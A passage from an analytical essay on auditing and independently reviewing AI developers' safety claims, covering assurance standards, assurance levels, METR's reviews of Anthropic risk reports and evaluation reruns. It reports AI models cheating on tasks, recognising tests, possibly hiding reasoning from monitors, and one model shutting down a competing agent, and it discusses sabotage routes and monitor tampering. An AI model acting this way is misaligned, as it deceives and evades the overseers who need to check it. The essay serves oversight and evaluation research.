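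IESBA, the accountants' international ethics board, points out that ISAE 3000 will then no longer apply to sustainability assurance in countries that adopt IAASB's standards. ISAE 3410, the separate standard for greenhouse gas statements, will no longer apply either. The change probably matters little for system cards, which aren't sustainability reports in the usual sense. An accountant providing assurance on a system card would presumably still work under ISAE 3000, and the 2021 guidance on prose would remain relevant.

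### The expert panel under audit

The invented system card contains the sentence "Outside experts judged that it gave novices limited help." That sentence makes at least six assertions: that the experts exist, that they are independent of the company, that they have relevant expertise, that they examined this model and not an earlier version, that "limited" fairly represents their conclusions, and that the company hasn't left out an important dissent.

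Most of these are facts an auditor could check, but "limited" is as vague as "minimal". Before accepting the work, the auditor would ask the company to fix that sentence. The company could rewrite it as a fact, such as "Four of five outside experts rated the help at 2 or lower on a five-point scale", and publish the scale. It could instead define "limited", for example by saying that novices with the model complete at most 10% more steps of a laboratory protocol correctly than novices with a search engine. If it did neither, it could mark the sentence as outside the audit, and readers would know that the auditor hadn't checked one of the card's most important claims.

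The lack of agreed criteria for AI is an obstacle to giving an auditor's opinion. According to the IAASB, a company that measures its emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol can assume that readers will understand its figures without further explanation. AI developers have no equally settled rules for measuring how much a model helps a novice. Someone has to decide who counts as a novice, what tools the comparison group may use, how long both groups get and how hard the testers should try to draw help out of the model. ISAE 3000 lets each company settle these questions for itself, provided that the resulting criteria are suitable and available to readers. One company could therefore set its threshold for "limited help" at 10% and another at 30%, and both could publish cards with that same claim and a clean opinion.

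With a definition in place, the auditor could decide which errors matter. Few readers would care if the company had written "five experts" and there were only four. They would care more if two of the experts had recently worked for the company. An error would be most serious if the company's own rules required extra safeguards for anything beyond limited help and the panel's ratings were close to that threshold. The auditor could write to the experts directly so that the company could not filter their answers.

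Suppose the auditor found that one expert was a former employee, that the trial ended a day early, and that one novice's alarming result appeared only in an appendix. Each might be excusable alone, but all three make the model look safer, so the auditor would have to weigh them together.

With limited assurance, the auditor would then report finding nothing to suggest that the company had misdescribed the panel's judgement. With reasonable assurance, the auditor would state that the description was fair by the company's published definition. Both conclusions are about the company's account of the panel.

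### Four assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI companies as well as their documents, and to make clear how deeply they looked. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long an audit lasts, what the auditor can see and how they use that access. The table summarizes the levels and includes Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 view of their readiness. "Red-teaming" means trying to make a system misbehave.

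| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it cannot exclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
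| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
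| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant internal communications | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; model weights; short-notice inspections of facilities | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

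Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are better at finding mistakes than lies. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and can expect to find only glaring problems, such as a basic failure in a safeguard. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppy safety practices or a company that published only its best results. But even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled resemble the rest.

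An auditor working at a higher AAL would have been more likely to find the gap in Anthropic's biological filters for contractor traffic. An AAL-1 auditor who tested the model through an API would probably have missed it. An AAL-2 auditor could have found it in the logs of the human-feedback platforms, but only by choosing to sample those platforms. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default and monitoring is continuous, so an auditor would have had a much better chance of noticing it.

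When Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels, they described the upper two, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Their 2027 dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Even AAL-2 may be harder to achieve than it looks, because it calls for accredited auditors, and an accreditation programme was still only one of their recommendations.

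They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. By that estimate, an AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

The names of the levels could confuse anyone used to accountants' reports. AAL-2 and AAL-3 are called "moderate" and "high" assurance, terms that the IAASB does not accept in conclusions under ISAE 3000. An AI auditor can freely use the accountants' methods, but may not describe the work as "based on" ISAE 3000 after following only some of its requirements, since readers might take that for full compliance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

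In the accountants' system, the level describes confidence in the conclusion, so an accountant can give reasonable assurance on a single indicator. A higher AAL means that the auditor has looked both more closely and more widely. The wider scope makes it less likely that a clean audit of one product will leave a riskier one elsewhere in the company unnoticed, but the AALs have no obvious label for a very thorough check of one claim. An insurer who mainly wants to know whether the filters were on might prefer the accountants' system.

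An accountant's opinion usually covers a fixed period, such as a financial year, but AI companies can change a filter or a system prompt within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish the assumptions behind their findings and treat the findings as expired once those assumptions no longer hold.

### Checking a company against its own framework

In a narrower engagement, the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The company has already published the criteria, as California requires of large developers, and the auditor doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for AAL-2 is partly of this kind, because the auditor confirms that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment.

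The framework would still have to qualify as suitable criteria, and some frameworks would have difficulty doing so. The IAASB says reliable criteria need definitions with little or no ambiguity, but OpenAI called its own framework's wording ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had to raise the problem with OpenAI at the outset, and the two might have settled the meaning before the release, so that OpenAI didn't have to argue about it in the press afterwards.

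Companies also revise their frameworks and commitments. The IAASB accepts new criteria if the company has a reasonable basis for the change and explains it, but not arbitrary changes that remove bad news. Anthropic narrowed a commitment in its Opus 4.6 card, which would probably be acceptable because it recorded the change and gave a reason. A company that dropped a threshold just before its next model was due to cross it would need a stronger justification.

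A company can pass a compliance review even if its framework is weak. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. A compliance review also leaves much of the system card unchecked, because a company may follow every procedure and then describe the results too favourably. A compliance review may still be the best place to start, because the company has put its promises in writing and would find it hard to dismiss a broken one as a difference of opinion.

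### Laws that require audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act largely follows the California and New York laws, but neither of those requires an annual audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California.

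The Act's whistleblower protections and duty to file disclosures with the state start on January 1, 2027, and its duties to have a safety framework and an annual audit start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That left about eighteen months from the signing for companies to find auditors and for someone to work out what the auditors should look for. The Act also has rules on auditors' access, record keeping and publishing results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

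Supporters of auditing can fairly call Illinois SB 315 progress. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a significant change from letting companies report on their own compliance, and compares it with the audits the EU requires under its Digital Services Act. Developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide, so companies based in California will probably have to commission audits too.

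However, Skadden describes the Illinois audit as an audit of the developer's compliance, which sounds closer to a framework review than to an opinion on whether a system card is accurate and fair. The audit's value will depend largely on whether auditors compare the published risk summary with the internal assessment behind it, which no outside reader can do. If they check only that the company published its transparency report, they will add little to what readers can see for themselves.

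California legislators have considered regulating AI auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out certain audits, and that people could use to report misconduct. SB 813, from the same session, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. An early version offered developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. A register would help customers identify auditors but not judge the quality of their work. A legal defence would give companies a stronger reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

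## The case for expert review of the developer's argument

An auditor needs criteria, and there are no agreed criteria yet for calling an AI model's risk "low". Supporters of expert review would rather treat "low" as the conclusion of an argument and have specialists examine whether the company's reasons are true and whether they support that conclusion. To do that well, the specialists have to read the non-public version of the document, question the staff who know the details, and publish the points on which they disagree.

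The invented system card ends with "We judge the risk to be low." A specialist would begin by asking why. The company might answer that the model is too poor at biology to help an attacker, and that the filters would block any such help anyway. But if the company tested the model's biology skills with the filters on, the poor scores may only show that the filters work, and the company has one reason rather than the two it claimed. An accountant could confirm that both statements were accurate without noticing this overlap.

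METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. In the first three, METR split the company's case into its main claims and graded each on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed it. METR also graded its own objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. Because METR grades the reasoning separately from its own belief, it can agree with a claim and still find the company's argument for it weak.

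Specialists can also ignore the company's argument and build their own. This lets them choose the questions, whereas reviewers who start from the company's document tend to focus on the issues it raises. METR has also tried this approach, in an assessment of risk across a whole company. In a June 2026 progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) said that broad analysis and deep access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also thought that repeating such an assessment periodically was a much more promising way to study misalignment than assessing one model on the day of its release. However, this approach requires a company to give outsiders far more access than it does when it hands over a draft and answers questions.

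A third possibility is to review the method before there are any results. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with downloadable weights. It recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to judge how dangerous the models could be, and in October it published the recommendations with an account of OpenAI's follow-up. Advice is easy to act on at this stage. Once a company has run a badly designed test, a reviewer can only criticize it, as METR later did with a survey at Anthropic. However, a reviewer of methods can't say whether the model is safe, and must check later whether the company took the advice.

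### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for requirements it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". They defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

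METR had about two months for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers describe receiving the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument needed, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that METR had seen the model's actual reasoning, not a summary of it.

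METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers to the checklist, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. This is a good way to catch a company misdescribing itself, but METR had done only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview could not show much more than that.

A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down a bad plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the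 amount might not have been negligible. The first answer need not have been dishonest, but Anthropic had evidently not checked closely enough until an outsider with the right to ask a second question did so.

The discovery also strengthened METR's main objection, that Opus 4 might do a lot of what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which would never appear in the written text. METR also thought Anthropic was too sure the model had not recognised its alignment tests as tests. And Anthropic had argued that some kinds of sabotage required actions too complex for the model, but had not explained how it worked out their complexity.

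An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues in the published review were new, so the drop probably understates how many of the earlier issues Anthropic addressed. METR raised no critical issues, agreed with the report's conclusion, and found the evidence for the most important parts of the report rigorous enough to support that conclusion.

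Anthropic edited the report in response to the reviews. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's speaker later said that METR, which had no financial relationship with the company, had disagreed on some details but agreed that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. That was a fair summary of METR's review, although the review's wording was inconsistent. Its executive summary calls the risk "low", and its detailed assessment calls the risk of internal use "very low". Anthropic later considered a change from one of these labels to the other significant enough to announce.

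### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same overall rating, very low but not negligible, and supported it with four claims. The first was that the model's training was relatively unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals. The second was that the company's alignment tests had found no evidence of such goals, and the third was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The fourth was that the model could not do ambitious harm under the company's safeguards because it had too little ability to reason secretly or follow long plans.

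For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of its internal critique and a copy of the report with five redacted passages restored. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete.

One of METR's two major objections was that the alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. Some of the scenarios were artificial, so the model might recognise them as tests, and METR knew of misbehaviour that made it wonder what else the tests had missed. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, against 5 for Opus 4.5, although it warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden dangerous goals from the tests. Doubts about the tests also weakened Anthropic's case on three of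 the eight routes to catastrophe it considered, because Anthropic relied on the same tests for all three.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had shown very little about the limits of the model's capabilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a staff survey in which "0 of 16 participants" thought better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found this somewhat overstated. According to the system card, three of the sixteen had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. METR wrote that they changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them.

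The public never saw some of Anthropic's replies in full. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained privately and METR withdrew the objection, so readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but not what it was. In another private reply, Anthropic admitted methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden side task unnoticed, and said that the true score was probably lower than it had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

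After Anthropic revised the report on March 3, METR wrote a second version of its review that left out two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the one about the original draft, so readers could see what Anthropic had written before the criticism. METR accepted the overall rating but said it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

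### Sixteen employees and a missing answer, May 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had a separate section on models that could do research by themselves. Such models might speed up dangerous work in many fields, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

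The first step of that argument depended heavily on the survey. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of the same sixteen employees. In March, METR had called the presentation of the survey a minor problem, but now it asked to see how Anthropic had carried out the survey.

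On March 6, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement with the survey's questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of faster AI progress. METR sent back a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. The final review, published on May 8 after nine weeks of work, covered only one section of the report.

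The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher. Five of the sixteen participants gave an answer more worrying than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and then wrote in the February report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also expected assessments like this to become "substantially more ambiguous" in future.

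But METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered "no" to the question. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but Anthropic had still counted a missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate result was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

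METR had repeated the mistake in its March review, which said that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It had sent that review to Anthropic for clearance on March 4, two days before it received the supplement. An expert with the unredacted report could see that the survey had been presented too favourably, but needed the records behind the report to see that the count was wrong.

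Moving one of sixteen answers from "no" to "unknown" wouldn't change many people's view of the risk. METR still rated the miscount as a significant issue, and its other objections show why the survey was such weak evidence even with the right count.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. Anthropic would have got the same result if all fifteen had thought it was 40%, and a 40% chance of reaching a dangerous capability is not a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write down a percentage.

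The survey's presentation also indicated to staff which answer was convenient. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the tier of precautions that a high score might trigger, and told participants at the start that it was a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought it plausible that this led people to understate the model's capabilities, but rated the problem as minor.

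Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if it put no pressure on them, following up this way could correct only errors that overstated the risk. An employee who misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely" got no chance to change the answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

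Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if one in ten Anthropic staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would have a nearly one in five chance of including none of them. METR was also unconvinced that people could answer the question well. Its own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately, especially when they have spent little time with a model and have to guess what it could do at its best.

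METR had two further objections that would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. The first was that Anthropic had neither argued that AI research was a good early proxy for research in other fields nor compared the fields. METR thought it probably was a good proxy, but lacked the expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity to settle the matter. The second was that Anthropic had considered only complete automation. If a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously.

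In its review of Anthropic's argument, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research or come close to it, and that the overall risk was very low. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that this inability was enough to call the risk low.

Anthropic was expected to make two corrections. It would clarify that one participant had never directly given the negative answer, and it would add "modest" to its description of the software improvements participants were asked to imagine, because omitting the word slightly overstated the result. In a second review, METR (2026) assumed these changes would be made and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it kept all its other objections. The survey had still left out an answer option for its sixteen participants, and changes in wording could not fix that.

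METR concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" the report's conclusion. Without other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence outside the report. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which helped but was not enough. METR also had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

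### Assuring the conclusion or the document

In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but declined to vouch for the report, which it found inadequate. Anthropic and its critics could therefore both cite the review truthfully. A reviewer can use any evidence to vouch for a conclusion, but vouching for a report means confirming that it describes its evidence fairly and that this evidence supports the conclusion.

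Conversely, a company might report every test honestly, reason carefully from the results and still be wrong, because the model had an ability that nobody managed to elicit. A reviewer could then approve the document without making a mistake and still regret it later.

Which kind of assurance matters more depends on what the reader has to decide. A hospital choosing whether to use Opus 4.6 in May 2026 mainly needed to know whether the model was dangerous, so METR's view was useful to it however weak Anthropic's report was. A regulator deciding how much to rely on Anthropic's next report had more reason to care about the quality of this one. The outside evidence that supported the conclusion where the report fell short was about Opus 4.6 and would not apply to a stronger model, but Anthropic could easily have used the same survey again.

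When METR published its review of Opus 4.6 in May, Anthropic had already had a more capable model for months. METR noted that the review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said the company first had models of that class in February.

The outside evidence, months of uneventful public use, was also unavailable when Anthropic released the model. It is never available for a model that a company uses only internally. If reviewers accept conclusions on this kind of evidence, a company can publish a weak argument at release and rely on later uneventful use to support its conclusion. This approach fails when the company releases a model for which the conclusion is false.

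METR's severity grades don't always reflect how weak a document is. METR defines a critical issue as one likely to make it reject the report's conclusion. It reported none in May, but it had already accepted the conclusion based on outside evidence. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some of the same flaws critical if the answers weren't good enough. METR's grades for reasoning are therefore a better guide to how well a company argued than the absence of critical issues.

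After the two corrections, Anthropic's account of the survey was fair, so an accountant hired only to check that account could have approved it. METR also asked whether such a survey could show what Anthropic wanted it to show. This is the best argument for bringing in specialists, since a reviewer needs some understanding of the risk, as well as of the records, to notice that "below 50%" is useless for establishing "very low".

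### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, with very different levels of access. The first covered misalignment, a risk whose rating Anthropic had raised to "low" after its models misbehaved in controlled tests. Mythos 5, for instance, had shut down a competing agent in a shared environment, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). The section also covered Model 2, which had no record of public use because it was unreleased.

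Anthropic now sets out its case as eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims, which makes it much easier for a reviewer to say where the argument fails. The third claim in its August *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and its alignment tests. It says the first and last make such misalignment "unlikely", while the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

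Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each argument alone cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their starting value. Four independent arguments would cut them to one eighty-first, but if all four depend on researchers noticing misbehaviour that a careful model would conceal, the remaining odds could be much closer to a third. METR had already found in March that Anthropic was relying on one set of alignment tests in several places, so shared dependence would be an obvious thing for a reviewer to examine.

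In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had just given other METR staff employee-level access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, but this review had begun under the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and its feedback led to minor changes but no new conclusions. In a heading, thezvi said that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, much the same split as in May.

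Among the section's limitations, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. METR had raised both points in earlier reviews. A company gives readers a better report when it includes its critics' objections, even if it doesn't change its rating.

The second review, published on November 5, again covered automated research. METR carried it out during a longer investigation for which Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. In the same week, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR found the pace had roughly doubled.

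METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR had shared Anthropic's view of the model but objected to the evidence for it, whereas this time it doubted one of the company's judgements about the models themselves.

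The two positions are compatible, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low. The disagreement matters because a company that notices the warning late has less time to prepare for the next models. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know that the company had anything to prepare for.

### Private judgement and public evidence

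Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, raises a more basic doubt about this sort of work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make the structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. She thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science is ready. She argues that the field cannot develop proper standards if the evidence stays private and readers have to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

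Supporters of expert review can use the May case to answer part of this. METR published the survey's title, its lowest answer option and some of its wording, none of which appeared in the February report. Anyone can now read that wording and decide whether METR was too harsh. Reviewers can therefore make evidence public as well as judge it in private, if the company lets them publish what they saw.

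Cotra's doubt is more persuasive where the company's private answers reassured the reviewers. METR accepted Anthropic's explanation of the change in Opus 4.6's willingness to help with safety research, and it received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. Another equally qualified panel might have wanted the full messages or called the narrow answer options a critical issue. METR defines each severity grade in one sentence, and it has no shared standard that would lead a second team to the same grades from the same evidence.

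## The case for rerunning the evaluations

Supporters of rerunning the evaluations want evidence that doesn't depend on whose judgement a reader trusts. If a model gave harmful answers to 20 of 500 requests, another team using the same model and requests should get roughly the same number. Reviewers and auditors also work largely from records that the company supplies, so a transcript the company has mislabelled can mislead them too. An assessor who reruns the test produces new records. METR's own measurements of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it where Anthropic's report had not.

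Second measurements are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 AI models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had scored the same thing, their results diverged in 94 of 181 cases. Readers therefore can't assume that a second measurement would agree with the first, though this doesn't mean that half of all developers' scores are wrong, because organisations often use different settings.

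### Four ways to repeat a result

People use "rerun" for at least four checks, which catch different mistakes. The one that requires the fewest resources is rescoring saved transcripts. The assessor applies the scoring rule again to the model's recorded answers and compares the totals. This catches miscounts, and half-answers that the developer wrongly counted as refusals. It also shows how much the result depends on the grader, which is often another AI model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the grading model fixed and changed only the wording of its instructions. Scores for requests about copyright moved by up to 39.6 percentage points, while scores for harassment didn't move at all. Some models in the middle of the safety ranking swapped places.

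Rescoring can't show whether the company kept every transcript, or whether the model would answer the same way again. A grader can also repeat its mistakes. In one experiment for *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers graded the same saved answers five times and got a unanimous verdict on 98.67% of them. But their script recorded an answer as safe whenever the call to the grader failed, and didn't save the number of failures, so grading the answers again with that script would not have exposed the problem.

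Repeating the same test on the same checkpoint shows how much of a result is due to chance. The same researchers ran four checkpoints twice on 200 prompts. In the first run, a model trained with a method called GRPO gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the baseline model. In the second, it gave them 5.5 points less often than the baseline. Chance changed which model looked safer, even though the researchers had set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which in theory should produce identical answers in both runs.

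The variation can be larger with AI agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of a 95-task test 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the grader, which wrote new marking criteria for each run. A developer and an assessor could therefore get results 18 tasks apart without either making a mistake. Individual results can also vary widely when the overall score barely changes. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a coding test gave nearly the same overall score, but 16 of the 32 test items passed in some runs and failed in others. This matters for a safety test because one of the unstable items might be a question about nerve agents.

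An exact repeat also repeats any error in the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, to test whether AI models could break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 23 consistent results were therefore for an easier task than AISI intended. AISI found and disclosed the error and plans to test two starting positions.

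Writing new test items of the same kind shows whether a result depends on the particular questions. The model may have seen the old ones in training, or the developer may have adjusted the safety training until the model passed them. OpenAI does a version of this check. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. An outsider can go further by never showing the developer the new items. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Anthropic has stopped disclosing certain details about test material that leaked into its training data. This makes the check more useful for Anthropic's models than it was before. The main difficulty is that the new items may be harder than the old ones. Running an older model on both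 sets would show whether they are.

Finally, an assessor can design a different test of the same claim. If a company says that its model stays within the limits users set, the assessor can invent a new situation that encourages the model to cross them. Repeating the company's own test can't show whether the claim holds outside that test. But a conflicting result is hard to interpret, because the two tests measure slightly different things. Brundage and colleagues, whose AAL-2 audits would include some reruns, also want auditors to be free to design their own tests, and to define their own metrics rather than only validate the company's.

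### What the developer has to disclose

An assessor can't repeat a test from its score alone. Eight things have to match between the two runs, or the developer has to disclose them so that readers can allow for the differences:

- The checkpoint. Apollo Research, for example, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, not the one OpenAI released.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of cases without a policy on when to ask for approval, and in 8.0% with one.
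- Whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product.
- The harness, including which tools the model could use and how much it could remember.
- The sampling settings, such as how much randomness the developer allowed and how long the model could reason.
- The number of attempts an attacker gets.
- The grader, including the exact wording of its instructions.
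- Exclusions. Developers and assessors often drop runs that fail for technical reasons, and *HarnessRisk* (2026) warns that such failures are unlikely to be spread randomly across models.

*HarnessRisk* also keeps such records well. Each published run includes the version of the test case and harness, the model's identifier, its settings, the grader's verdict and a note on whether the researchers excluded the run. Few others do this. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat them. In 180 cases where a developer and a third party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers filled in none of the basic fields and the third parties filled in only 16.6% on average.

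Reports on chemical and biological risks have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found all of them weak on example test questions and on how the developer had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Developers who keep the questions secret could still show them to an assessor in confidence and publish the number of attempts and the reasoning setting.

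Without the developer's evaluation settings, an assessor who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer made a mistake. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice. It had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the original scores with the correct configuration might well have failed, and might have blamed their own set-up.

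### Models that change or disappear

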